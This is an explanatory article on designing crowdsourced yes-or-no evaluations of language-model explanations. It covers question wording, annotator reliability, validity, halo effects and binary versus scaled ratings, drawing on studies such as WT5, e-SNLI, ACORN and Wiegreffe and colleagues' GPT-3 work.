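# Crowdsourced yes-or-no evaluation of generated explanations: question design, annotator pools and reliability

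## What does a yes-or-no crowd evaluation of explanations consist of?

A crowdsourced yes-or-no evaluation measures the quality of explanations that a language model writes. Researchers recruit and pay people online, show each explanation to several of them, and ask short questions: Is it fluent? Is it factually accurate? Does it leave out anything important? Is it correct overall? They then report the share of explanations that got a yes.

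A generated explanation is free text in which a model says why an answer, label or claim is right. In *WT5?!*, for example, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a model to label a film review "negative" and add the explanation "the acting was terrible". The judges are usually crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and are not required to have subject expertise. An expert is a judge with subject knowledge or training in the evaluation task, though studies differ on who counts as one. A criterion is a quality that a question asks about, such as fluency.

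Suppose someone asks a model why the sky is blue, and the model writes: "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light more, since blue light has a longer wavelength." The four questions have these answers:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it fluent? | Yes | The sentence is grammatical and easy to follow. |
| Is it factually accurate? | No | Blue light has a shorter wavelength than most visible light. |
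| Does it leave out anything important? | Depends on the standard | It gives a cause, but not the reason why the sky isn't violet. |
| Is it correct overall? | No | The false statement is the reason on which the explanation rests. |

Nobody can answer the question in the third row until someone specifies the explanation's purpose, because an omission is information that the explanation needed for its purpose and does not contain. For example, violet light has a shorter wavelength than blue and air scatters it even more, but the sky looks blue because sunlight contains less violet and human eyes are less sensitive to it. If an explanation left this out, a teacher of ten-year-olds would not consider it an omission, but an examiner in optics might.

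*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) applied two such standards within one dataset. Paid workers explained how pairs of sentences relate. If the first sentence implied the second, the explanation had to justify every part of the second that was new. If the first contradicted the second or left it open, the explanation only had to name one relevant element. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) describes another approach, for judging answers to questions about a document. Workers chose between "complete" and three degrees of missing information (minor, major, all), so that small and serious gaps received different ratings.

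The answer in the last row also depends on an unstated rule. A lenient worker could say yes because air does scatter blue light more. But if longer wavelengths scattered more, the sky would be red, so the stated cause would produce the opposite of what it is supposed to explain.

### Why not let software do the scoring?

Explanations have no answer key, so a program can't mark them the way it marks a multiple-choice test. One good explanation of why the sky is blue might name Rayleigh scattering, another might start from the red of a sunset, and the two could share hardly any words.

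The traditional workaround is to have a person write a reference explanation and count how many words and phrases the model's text shares with it. BLEU is the best-known score of this kind. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, points out that most datasets contain a single reference, so a valid text that uses different words scores low. A false text can just as easily score high. Changing "longer" to "shorter" in the sky explanation makes it true but leaves 16 of its 17 words the same, so the false version would score very well with the true one as reference.

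Camburu and colleagues found that their model's explanations scored about as high on BLEU as human ones, though far fewer of them were correct. They had three human explanations for each test item. Scored against the first two, the third got 22.51 and the model's explanations got 22.40. When they read the model's explanations for the 80 of the first 100 test items that it had labeled correctly, they found that 34.68% were correct, counting partial credit. Under the same grading, the human explanations in the dataset had an error rate of just under 10%.

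Sometimes the reference explanation is worthless. In one example that Narang and colleagues quote from CoS-E, a collection of crowd-written explanations for commonsense questions, the answer was "cooties" and the reference explanation was "american horror comedy film directed". Explanations that the researchers wrote by hand scored 0.51 on BLEU against that collection, while their model, which had been trained on it, scored 5.17.

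Newer metrics compare meanings instead of words and match human ratings somewhat better. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) measured how well various metrics correlate with human ratings, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no such relation. The best metric, BLEURT, reached 0.39 for how informative an explanation was and 0.34 for how clear it was. The BLEU variants ranged from 0.10 to 0.33. The researchers had already dropped the explanations on which raters were most evenly split, so these figures are for the easier cases. The choice of evaluation method can also reverse a ranking. In *Vichara* (2026), a study of explanations for Indian court judgments, automatic metrics favoured one model and legal experts favoured another.

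Researchers can also ask a second language model for the verdict, but results are mixed. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), which covered 24 explanations of software failures, model judges largely agreed with 12 people on whether an explanation gave the cause and a usable remedy, but agreed less on brevity. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), the scores of three model judges had no statistically significant correlation with those from a user study. Both studies used human answers to check the automatic ones, which is a large part of why human evaluation persists.

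### Convincing, true and faithful

A reader may find an explanation good for several different reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction the field still uses between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its answer.

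They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because a reader sees the text but not the computation behind it. Someone who understood the model well enough to compare the two would not need an explanation. Asking people whether an explanation is good therefore measures plausibility, whatever the researcher hoped to measure. Narang and colleagues concede that their own model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

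For *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, commonsense questions with the correct answers and had it explain why those answers were right. In a separate test without the answers, GPT-3 got 50.8% of the questions right. Crowd workers rated its explanations about equally well on most criteria whether or not GPT-3 would have chosen the answer itself. GPT-3 could therefore write convincing explanations for answers it had not reached, and high ratings did not distinguish those explanations from the others. The model is old, but the result concerns what ratings can detect, and newer models write more convincingly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, which researchers approach through indirect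 tests that can disagree.

Truth is separate from both plausibility and faithfulness. The sky explanation is false, yet many readers find it plausible, and it could be entirely faithful if the model's computation used the wrong fact about wavelengths. A question about factual accuracy is meant to measure truth, but workers have to answer it from the text and whatever they know or look up. Workers who know nothing about wavelengths and look nothing up can judge only how convincing the sentence sounds. Much of the evidence on crowd evaluation depends on how often that happens.

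### A study from start to finish

Researchers first sample the generated explanations rather than pay people to judge all of them. Narang and colleagues sampled 100 explanations per dataset, and Wiegreffe and colleagues randomly sampled 250 per task. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that use the e-SNLI dataset typically sample 50 to 100 explanations and compare them by hand.

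Workers then see each explanation next to the question and the answer it is meant to support. Narang and colleagues showed the answer that the model had predicted. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed the correct answer, because in pilot studies they struggled to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. They also hid the alternatives and told workers to treat the given answer as right even if they doubted it. This isolates the quality of the explanation but no longer tests the model's answer and explanation together.

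Each question should ideally cover one criterion, so that a worker who spots a factual error does not mark down the grammar as well. Narang and colleagues asked only whether the explanation supports the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues covered seven qualities. Workers first saw the explanation alone and judged whether it was factual and grammatical. They then saw the question and answer, and judged whether the explanation added anything new, whether the new material was relevant and sufficient, and whether the whole was acceptable. Such studies often use acceptability in place of overall correctness, though it is a looser notion. *A Unified Encoder-Decoder Framework with Entity Memory* (2022) explicitly instructed workers to ignore correctness when they rated fluency. Small changes in wording can matter a good deal, as the next section shows.

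Several workers independently judge each explanation, five in the WT5 study and three in the GPT-3 study. Narang and colleagues included a question with a known answer in every batch of ten. If a worker got it wrong, they threw out the batch and had someone else redo it.

Evaluators then combine the raters' answers into one verdict per explanation. Narang and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if most of its five raters said yes. Wiegreffe and colleagues reported results under two rules. 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for the commonsense questions passed when all three workers had to accept an explanation, and 77.9% passed when at least two had to. Both figures come from the same answers about the same explanations, so a reported share means little without the rule used to calculate it.

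The share of explanations that workers approve also needs a baseline. On CoS-E, workers approved 30% of the WT5 model's explanations but only 16% of the human-written references. On e-SNLI, they approved 90% of the model's explanations and 78% of the references. These comparisons show that the model's explanations did better than those written by hurried crowd workers, but not that the model explained better than a careful person would.

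### Agreement is not accuracy

Workers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. For example, five workers might all judge the sky explanation factually accurate because they half remember that the colour of the sky has to do with scattering and wavelengths, and the sentence contains both words. Five more workers might make the same mistake the following week.

Reliability is how consistently judges give the same answer to the same item. Validity is whether the answers measure the quality they are meant to measure. The ten workers are perfectly reliable, but their answers on this item are not a valid measure of accuracy. Low reliability is also a problem, because answers that depend on who is answering are a poor measure of anything. Clinciu and colleagues found explanations that one person rated as very clear and another as very unclear. Careful judges can also disagree. If three workers say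 that the sky explanation leaves out nothing important and two disagree, all five may have read it closely but applied different standards.

Researchers often report reliability as chance-corrected agreement, which is agreement beyond what the workers' overall rates of yes and no would produce by chance. If two workers each say yes to 90 out of 100 explanations at random, without reading them, they will still agree on about 82. Measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this, so that 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

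Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change how reliable the judges appear. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), human evaluators scored a model's legal explanations from 0 to 2 and gave the same score 83.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.31. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about three quarters of the items, probably because most explanations got the same score. When scores vary this little, kappa can be low even if the judges are good.

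Correlation is a looser standard than agreement. A strict worker and a lenient one can rank explanations in much the same order, and so correlate well, even if one says yes twice as often as the other. Neither measure shows whether the answers are correct when both sets come from the crowd. To assess validity, a researcher has to compare the workers' answers with a more trustworthy source outside the crowd.

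### Why crowds, and for what

Researchers use crowds to save money and time. Becker and colleagues note that researchers often avoid human evaluation or keep it small because of the expense, especially when it involves experts. Crowd work is cheaper. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid $15 an hour, which came to $0.20 for accept-or-reject verdicts on five explanations, a task that took under 40 seconds. At that price, three verdicts on each of 250 explanations cost about $30 before platform fees. Asking the full set of questions instead, at $0.25 per explanation per worker, costs just under $190. They later collected about 19,000 verdicts for each of their two tasks, a number that would be hard to get from specialists. Narang and colleagues also cite the scale of their experiments as their reason for using a crowd, and add that they kept the question simple because many raters were not language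 experts.

The other reason is that crowd workers resemble ordinary readers more than researchers do. How much this matters depends on which of two questions a study is designed to answer.

One aim is to measure whether readers can follow the explanation and whether it convinces them. The natural standard for this is the judgment of a sample of the people who will read it. A physicist can only predict whether the sky explanation is clear to lay readers, who can judge that directly. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor sees flawed reasoning in it. A researcher measuring plausibility should count both reactions and record who gave each.

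The other aim is to measure what is true, so the workers' opinions matter only so far as they track the facts. Experts are the natural standard for this aim, though they too make mistakes and disagree. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a study of how AI assistants treat their users' autonomy, had 468 Prolific workers assess 900 assistant responses, about five assessments each, but states that crowd workers are "not a source of ground truth". When the researchers inspected cases where the workers and a model judge disagreed, they tended to side with the model, and suggested that the workers might have lacked knowledge or time.

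The four questions differ in how much they depend on readers' opinions. Fluency is largely a matter of opinion, while factual accuracy depends on what is true. Omission involves both, since an expert knows what a full explanation would contain and the intended reader knows what they still don't understand. Overall correctness becomes more a matter of opinion when a study asks whether an explanation is "acceptable". Wiegreffe and colleagues call acceptability subjective and warn that judgments from workers in mainly Western, English-speaking countries may not hold for other populations.

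## How should the four questions be worded?

Even simple questions can be ambiguous. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, borrow the example "Is there a dog in this image?" A worker may wonder whether the dog has to be a real animal, whether a partly visible dog counts, and whether a wolf counts. They describe a remedy in which workers first point out ambiguous examples, and a few of these are labeled and added to the instructions before the real work starts. They also warn against very long instructions, because workers can't remember them and then answer slowly or inconsistently.

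The four questions about explanations have more borderline cases than the dog question does. They also differ in what a worker has to see to answer them.

### Fluency

A worker needs only the text to judge fluency. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, defines fluency as a quality of the generated text alone. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports on a contest between systems that turn structured data into sentences, in which workers rated how natural each text was without seeing the data.

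Published wordings ask about different things. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked "Is this statement grammatical?" *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) asked "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2021) asked about grammar and also whether the explanation tells a coherent story. It asked about coherence because earlier systems had built their explanations by picking sentences from different parts of a long fact-checking report, so each sentence could be fine while the whole was disjointed. Most of those disjointed explanations would have passed a question about grammar alone.

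The native-speaker wording works less well than it used to. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020), workers gave a model's texts a higher average fluency score than the human-written ones on three datasets. A worker today might also answer "no" because a text sounds like a chatbot, which is a judgment about style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) explicitly instructs its language model judge not to count sounding too casual, too academic or not human-written as a fluency defect.

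The most likely misreading is to treat an error of meaning as an error of language. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* quotes a generated sentence in which an airport "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif". The sentence is grammatical, but Shehbaz Sharif is a politician, and the researchers suspected that workers marked such sentences down for fluency. The 2026 instructions tell the judge not to penalise false, implausible or unsupported claims, or incomplete answers, unless they make the visible text hard to read. Stray symbols and corrupted formatting count if they disrupt reading. Human workers could use the same rules, which would classify the sky explanation as fluent.

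### Factual accuracy

"Is it factually accurate?" can mean that the statements are true, or that they agree with a document. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024), in *ACORN*, asked whether the stated facts are generally true. *The SelectGen Challenge* (2021) used a true-or-false judgment of whether the output is consistent with the input and adds nothing invented.

Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, point out that a summary may add a true fact that is missing from its source. A sentence stating that fact would pass a test of truth but fail a test of consistency with the source. The wording therefore has to specify either "true" or "supported by the document below", and in the second case the worker has to see the document.

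If the standard is truth, the instructions should also specify whether annotators should look things up. Wiegreffe and colleagues link their factuality question to psychological work on whether an explanation fits what the receiver already believes and seems likely to them. That is reasonable to measure, but it is closer to plausibility than to truth.

Workers cannot judge some explanations as true or false. One human-written explanation in the e-SNLI dataset reads "the person is not necessarily training his horse", which nobody can assess without knowing who the person is. Wiegreffe and colleagues offered the option "needs more information to judge" for such cases. Other explanations make no general claim. In ACORN, one explanation for why a shirt no longer had a hole was "I desire to look good", and workers chose the "N/A" option for its factuality.

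Offering an N/A option can change the reported accuracy. By majority vote, workers called 84% of ACORN's explanations factual, 4% not factual and 10% N/A, meaning they contained no facts. Without the option, the reported accuracy would depend on how workers answered for that 10%. It would be 84% if they all answered "no" and 94% if they all answered "yes".

A common mistake is to confuse truth with relevance. One dataset includes the question of what a cat can do if it can't talk, with the answer "meow" and the explanation that the cat is a small carnivorous mammal. That statement is true but doesn't explain the answer. Under ACORN's guidelines, annotators judge whether the statements are true regardless of their relevance, which a separate question covers.

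### Omissions

Omissions are the hardest of the four to ask about, because the worker has to know what the explanation should include. A worker who reads "longer wavelength" in the sky explanation can doubt the phrase or check it. But nothing in the explanation mentions violet, so only someone who already knows why violet is a problem will notice the omission.

Studies that give workers no reference ask for their impression of the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked "How much information does the explanation have to justify the answer?", with the options "not enough", "enough" and "too much". ACORN asked how much new information supports the answer, from "none" to "ample". A worker who answers "enough" felt that nothing was missing. That may be what the researcher wants to know if the explanation is for a lay audience, but it is weak evidence about what an expert would find missing.

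Workers who can see a source text can compare the generated text with it. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* showed workers the structured data and asked "Does the utterance provide all the useful information from the meaning representation?" In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), raters saw a reference text at the top of the page and judged how much of its meaning each version kept. The instructions added "This is not a question of fluency", presumably because raters tend to go back to judging how well a text reads.

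This method suits explanations less well, because a good explanation leaves out most of its source. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used reports by professional fact-checkers that averaged 904 words, while the fact-checkers' own summaries averaged 89. The question therefore has to be about important omissions. Under the paper's criterion, an explanation has good coverage if it contains the important information and "does not miss any important points that contribute to the fact check".

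Jolly and colleagues shortened this definition of coverage to say that the explanation "contains important and salient information for the fact check". They dropped the clause about missing points, which removed most of the test for omissions. An explanation that made one important point out of four would meet their definition but not the longer one.

The material shown to judges also matters. Jolly and colleagues describe showing them a claim, the verdict and two explanations to rank. Atanasova and colleagues had judges rank three explanations, one of which was the fact-checkers' own summary, unlabelled. Judges who see explanations side by side can easily spot a point that one includes and another omits, but the comparison doesn't help them notice a point missing from all of them.

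A third method is to give workers a list of required points. For summaries, Elangovan and colleagues recommend breaking a reference text into single facts, having evaluators check whether each is present, and using software to add up the score. They expect this to give more consistent results than asking evaluators to rate completeness on a scale of 1 to 5. For explanations, someone who knows the subject has to write the list, which adds work once per question rather than once per judgment. The expert then decides what is important, instead of the worker. The list also makes the standard public, so readers can dispute it.

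Two good explanations may answer the same question in different ways, and a list of points drawn from one will penalise the other. The list should therefore contain only points that every adequate answer needs, or allow alternatives. Elangovan and colleagues add that a list of facts can't capture qualities like coherence.

Evaluators can also test for omissions without asking about them. Atanasova and colleagues gave judges a claim and an explanation without the verdict and asked them to supply the verdict. If they couldn't, the explanation was missing something. Both judges found the information insufficient for 6.5% of the fact-checkers' own summaries, compared with 25% and 18.8% of the explanations from two models.

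Jolly and colleagues repeated the test with the options "true", "false" and "insufficient", and their results show that people can fail to notice missing information. On a dataset of health claims, neither judge ever chose "insufficient", yet one of them gave the wrong verdict for 15 of 30 explanations in one condition and 18 of 30 in the other. Some of those explanations may have been misleading rather than incomplete, but it is hard to believe that all 30 contained what the judge needed. The test is also useless when readers already know the answer. If the claim is that the sky is blue, for example, they can give the right verdict whatever the explanation leaves out.

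### The questionnaire of Wiegreffe and colleagues

Wiegreffe and colleagues designed a questionnaire for GPT-3's explanations, and nearly every design choice in it addresses a problem described above. Part 1 shows the explanation alone, and part 2 adds the question and the answer.

| Part | Question | Options | Who gets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | How factual is the statement? | False in general; true in part or only sometimes; true in general; can't tell without more information | Everyone |
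| 1 | Is this statement grammatical? | Yes; no | Everyone |
| 2 | Does it add facts, information or reasoning that the question and answer don't already state? | Yes; no | Everyone |
| 2 | Is the new information relevant to justifying the answer? | Yes; no | Those who found new information |
| 2 | How much information does the explanation have to justify the answer? | Not enough; enough; too much | Those who found the new information relevant |
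| 2 | Is the explanation acceptable? | Yes; no | Workers in a separate run |

The first question is used to judge both whether a statement is true and whether it is general enough to judge on its own. Any answer about truth counts as a sign that it is general enough, and "needs more information" counts as a sign that it isn't.

The questions about factuality and grammar come first because the researchers wanted workers to judge the statement in isolation. A worker who knows the answer may accept a dubious statement because it leads to the correct answer. The form also locks responses to the first part once the worker moves on, so workers can't revise their factuality judgments after seeing the context.

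Preliminary experiments prompted the question about new information because some explanations merely restated the original question with the answer filled in. To explain why the result of applying for a job is "being employed", GPT-3 wrote that applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome. This explanation is true and grammatical but adds almost nothing, so annotators asked only about truth and grammar would have rated it as perfect.

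Relevance and sufficiency are questions about the new information, so they make no sense to a worker who found none. Hiding them saves time and prevents meaningless answers. But each later question then covers a smaller and better set of explanations. The study collected 3,750 judgments on grammar but only 1,761 on sufficiency. A claim that 80% of explanations contained "enough" information could therefore refer to all explanations or only to those that reached the sufficiency question. For the sentence-pair task, the researchers removed one of these conditions and always asked about relevance.

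Wiegreffe and colleagues deliberately left "relevant" undefined because they held that an explanation is good to the extent that people find it satisfying. Earlier studies had mostly merged novelty, relevance and sufficiency into a single rating of how informative an explanation is, which they thought was too coarse to show what had gone wrong. They revised the form through three or four versions until agreement among workers was as high as they could get it. This is sensible, though making a question easier can also raise agreement without making the question better.

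The instruction to treat the given answer as correct matters because workers may well disagree with it. Some of the commonsense questions have several defensible options, partly because the dataset's creators chose tempting wrong answers. Other researchers avoided this problem by evaluating explanations only where the model had answered correctly, but Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that this may make the model look better than it is. Their method let them use a random sample instead.

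The control also disadvantages explanations that discuss the other answer options. ECQA is a collection of human-written explanations that say why the right option is right and why the others are wrong. Since the form hid the other options, the passages about them must have seemed unnecessary to workers, and ECQA was the only collection for which workers often chose "too much" information.

### What ACORN asked instead

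ACORN collected ratings of 3,500 explanations for two sets of commonsense questions. Its eight criteria overlap heavily with those of Wiegreffe and colleagues:

| Criterion | What workers decided | Options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supports | Which answer the explanation justifies | Any of the answers; none |
| Overall | How good it is as a whole | 1 to 5 stars |
| Well-written | Whether it is coherent, grammatical and fluent | Yes; no |
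| Related | Whether it is relevant to the question and answers | Yes; no |
| Factual | Whether the stated facts are generally true | Yes; no; N/A |
| New information | How much it adds in support of the answer | None; some; sufficient; ample |
| Unnecessary information | Whether any statement is superfluous | Yes; no |
| Contrastive | Whether it clearly shows the difference between the answers | Yes; no |

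The main difference is that ACORN's workers compared the answers and said which one the explanation supports, without having to pretend that a given answer was right. Researchers can then check whether the model chose the same answer. A mismatch means the model picked one option and argued for another, which Brassard and colleagues read as a lack of faithfulness. A match is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a model can argue consistently for an answer it reached in some other way.

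Explanations that discuss the alternatives fared better because workers had those alternatives in mind. A majority of workers found unnecessary information in only 11% of the ECQA explanations. The comparison with Wiegreffe and colleagues is rough because the samples, workers and exact questions all differed. Still, it suggests that what workers see on the screen can determine whether they consider the same kind of sentence helpful contrast or padding.

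ACORN also separates missing essential points from useless ones, which the "not enough, enough, too much" question combines. An explanation can have both faults, and a worker given a single scale has to choose which to report.

### Should overall correctness be a separate question?

Studies word the last question even more loosely than the others. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether the explanation is acceptable, Brassard and colleagues asked how good it is overall, and Atanasova and colleagues had judges rank explanations by overall quality. Even a question about "overall quality" can be narrow. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* asked judges to rate it in terms of grammar and fluency.

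To answer, a worker needs the question, the answer and the explanation, plus any source or list that the other questions use. Workers are most likely to misread the question by judging the answer instead of the explanation, which the given-answer instruction is meant to prevent. How they are told to treat partly good explanations can matter just as much. Wiegreffe and colleagues added a rule, marked "New!", that an explanation counts as acceptable if at least part of it is acceptable and sufficient, even if another part is nonsensical. That rule favours the lenient verdict on the sky explanation, while a rule that the stated reasons must be sound requires the strict one.

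Researchers could save a question by deriving the verdict from the other three, for example by counting an explanation as correct if it is fluent, accurate and complete. Whether that works depends on how closely people's overall verdicts follow the separate criteria. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this with Spearman correlations, which compare the order in which two sets of ratings put the items:

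| Attribute | Correlation with acceptability |
| --- | --- |
| Grammar | 0.31 |
| Generality | 0.25 |
| Support for the answer | 0.22 |
| Factuality | 0.17 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 |
| New information | 0.05 |

All of these are weak, and no single attribute comes close to replacing the overall verdict. It is also odd that grammar comes first, since workers were told to ignore minor grammar and spelling mistakes when judging acceptability.

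However, the order of the list is not very reliable. The figures pool explanations from GPT-3 and from three human-written collections. One of these, CoS-E, was badly written and nearly always unacceptable, which by itself raises the correlation for grammar. ECQA lowers the correlation for new information, because its explanations offered far more new information than GPT-3's did, but workers who couldn't see the alternatives accepted them less often. The figure for amount of information is probably also too low, because the coding ranks "too much" above "enough", although "enough" is the better answer.

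New information was by far the most important predictor of the star rating in ACORN, although it hardly mattered in the other study. Brassard and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the rating from the other criteria, and new information had 58% of the total weight, compared with 20% for factuality, 9% for unnecessary information and 7% for good writing. The two studies worded the question about new information differently, since ACORN's version has grades and includes a judgment of sufficiency. ACORN's workers also gave the star rating on the same form as the other ratings, even though the guidelines encouraged them to consider it independently.

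These results differ too much to show that readers use any particular formula to derive the verdict. Results for other kinds of text suggest the same. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compared human scores on different criteria across six tasks and found that most pairs had correlations below 0.5. One criterion can also depend on another even when their correlation is low. Gehrmann and colleagues describe an analysis of summaries in which language quality and coverage hardly correlated, yet no summary reached high coverage without good language. A formula that averages the criteria would miss that good language was necessary for high coverage but not sufficient.

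A stricter formula, in which any fault makes the explanation incorrect, has the opposite problem. Suppose an explanation of the blue sky gave the right cause but the wrong dates for the physicist who discovered it. Its reasoning would be sound, whereas the error in the earlier sky explanation is in the reason itself. Annotators would answer "no" to the factual question for both, and only a separate overall question can tell them apart.

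The overall question is worth asking, with the verdict derived from the other answers kept as a check. If workers often call an explanation accurate and complete but incorrect overall, either they have found a fault that the other questions miss or they have misunderstood a question. Researchers should examine those cases before reporting results.

### The halo effect

Separate questions are only useful if workers answer them independently. The halo effect, the tendency to let a general impression influence judgments of individual qualities, can prevent this. Elangovan and colleagues consider it a particular danger with language models, whose text is easy to read. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe a statement that is easy to process, so fluent prose can raise ratings for truth and completeness. Of 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading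 medical journals, 9 measured factual correctness and completeness with rating scales that fluency could bias in this way.

ACORN comes close to testing whether better writing raises an explanation's other ratings. Well-written explanations usually scored well on everything else, and to weaken that link, ACORN used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to polish some of the human-written explanations. The model was told to improve only the fluency. In CoS-E, workers called 34% of the originals and 72% of the polished versions well-written. The average factuality score, which counts true as 1, false as 0 and N/A as -1, also rose from 0.23 to 0.39. In a second collection, COPA-SSE, it rose from 0.58 to 0.78.

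This pattern is consistent with a modest halo effect but doesn't prove one, because better legibility could also produce it. A worker may be unable to judge a garbled sentence but can see that it states a fact once it is readable. The scoring makes that shift from N/A to true look large. Other ratings changed less or not at all: new information in COPA-SSE stayed almost the same, and relevance in CoS-E fell slightly. The polished items were also only a subset, so the averages don't compare exactly the same explanations.

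The usual countermeasure is to ask about different criteria in different tasks. The organisers of the data-to-text contest collected ratings of quality and naturalness in two separate crowd tasks to minimise the correlation between them. *RankME* (2018), one of the studies they cite for this, found that people can evaluate systems on several distinct criteria. Wiegreffe and colleagues likewise collected acceptability in a separate run, so the correlations above can't come from a worker's mood while filling in a single form.

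This evidence supports the practice but doesn't show how much it helps. The contest used relative ratings of texts written from structured data, and the effect may be larger or smaller for yes-or-no questions about explanations. Two groups of workers also make different random mistakes, which lowers the correlation between their answers, so a lower correlation doesn't prove that a halo has gone.

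Separate tasks cost more because someone has to read each explanation again for every question. If money is short, a cheaper partial measure is to lock the first answers before showing the context. The context then can't influence those answers, but a good first impression can still influence the later ones. For truth and completeness, Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting the text into single facts. Smooth prose is less likely to influence the answer to "Does blue light have a longer wavelength than most visible light?" than the answer to "Is this explanation accurate?"

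### A four-question form

The form below combines these choices. Workers see only the explanation when they answer the first two questions, and they can't change those answers later. They then see the original question, the intended reader and the required points, and are told to treat the answer being explained as correct. If the budget allows, different workers should answer the first two questions and the last two.

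The omission question needs rewording first. A yes to "Does it leave out anything important?" is bad, while a yes to any of the other three questions is good, so a worker who overlooks the difference will report a flawless explanation as incomplete. If the question is changed to "Does it include everything important?", a yes is always favourable, and researchers can find the omission rate by counting the noes. However, workers who tend to say yes will then make every explanation look better, so the batch should include explanations that are known to fail each question.

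If the intended reader of the sky explanation is a ten-year-old, the list has two points: air scatters sunlight, and it scatters blue light more than red.

| Question | What yes means | Borderline cases | Sky explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Is the explanation fluent? | The sentences are grammatical and easy to follow from one to the next. | False or silly claims: yes. Stiff or chatbot-like style: yes. A missing capital letter: yes. Stray symbols or a broken-off sentence that disrupts reading: no. | Yes |
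| 2. Are all its factual statements true? | You know each statement to be true or have looked it up. | True but irrelevant: yes. A harmless simplification: yes. One false detail among true ones: no. No statement that could be true or false: tick "states no facts". | No. Blue light has a shorter wavelength than most visible light. |
| 3. Does it contain every required point? | Each point on the list appears, in any wording. | A point that the reader would have to work out: no. A point that is there but wrong: yes, because question 2 covers the error. Extra material: ignore it. | Yes |
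| 4. Is it correct overall? | The reasons it gives really do account for the answer. | Clumsy language: yes. A false detail that the reasoning doesn't need: yes. A false reason: no. A missing point: no only if the reasoning fails without it. | No. The stated reason would make the sky red. |

For an examiner in optics, the list would also require the role of wavelength and the reason the sky isn't violet. The explanation mentions wavelength, so that point counts as present even though the explanation gets it wrong. It doesn't mention violet, so the third answer changes to no, while the other three stay the same.

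Some of these rules are arbitrary. A researcher could also count a misstated point as missing, because the reader still hasn't learned it. Whichever rule the researcher chooses, all workers should follow it and the published study should state it. Elangovan and colleagues suggest having a few experts apply the form independently to the same explanations before any crowd worker sees it, and revising the wording wherever the experts disagree.

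## What is gained and lost by offering only yes and no?

A share of yes answers is easy to understand. If workers say yes to 78 of 100 explanations, the result is 78%. An average of 3.9 on a five-point scale is harder to interpret, because it could come from explanations that are nearly all fairly good or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. The average also only makes sense if the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, point out that nobody can verify this. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with such scales assumed equal steps and only one justified the assumption. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem because it has only one step.

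Two options are also quick to explain, whereas a five-point scale needs a description of every point. They are quick to use too: workers in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study needed only seconds for each accept-or-reject verdict. However, a "no" doesn't show how bad the explanation is, and each worker has to decide how bad an explanation must be before rejecting it.

### Private thresholds

Suppose two workers are asked whether this explanation of the blue sky is factually accurate: "Air, which is mostly oxygen, scatters blue light more than red because blue light has a shorter wavelength." Both know that air is mostly nitrogen. One says no because the explanation contains a false statement, and the other says yes because it works just as well with nitrogen.

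Two workers might both rate an explanation containing a small slip at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. If nobody told them where to draw the line, the first might require 95 and answer no, while the second might require 70 and answer yes. The researcher sees only the two answers, and can't tell whether the workers used different thresholds or the second overlooked the slip.

Thresholds can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A writes three explanations that each deserve 60 out of 100, while two of model B's deserve 100 and the third deserves 40. A worker whose threshold is 50 says yes to all of A's explanations and to two thirds of B's, although B's average is 80 and A's is 60. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that a scale with few steps can reverse a preference in this way, but only if the two averages are less than one step apart. Each step covers a fifth of the range on a scale with five equal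 steps, but half of it with two options, so models that differ quite a lot can swap ranks. Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on the purpose, since someone who needs every explanation to be passable would rightly choose A.

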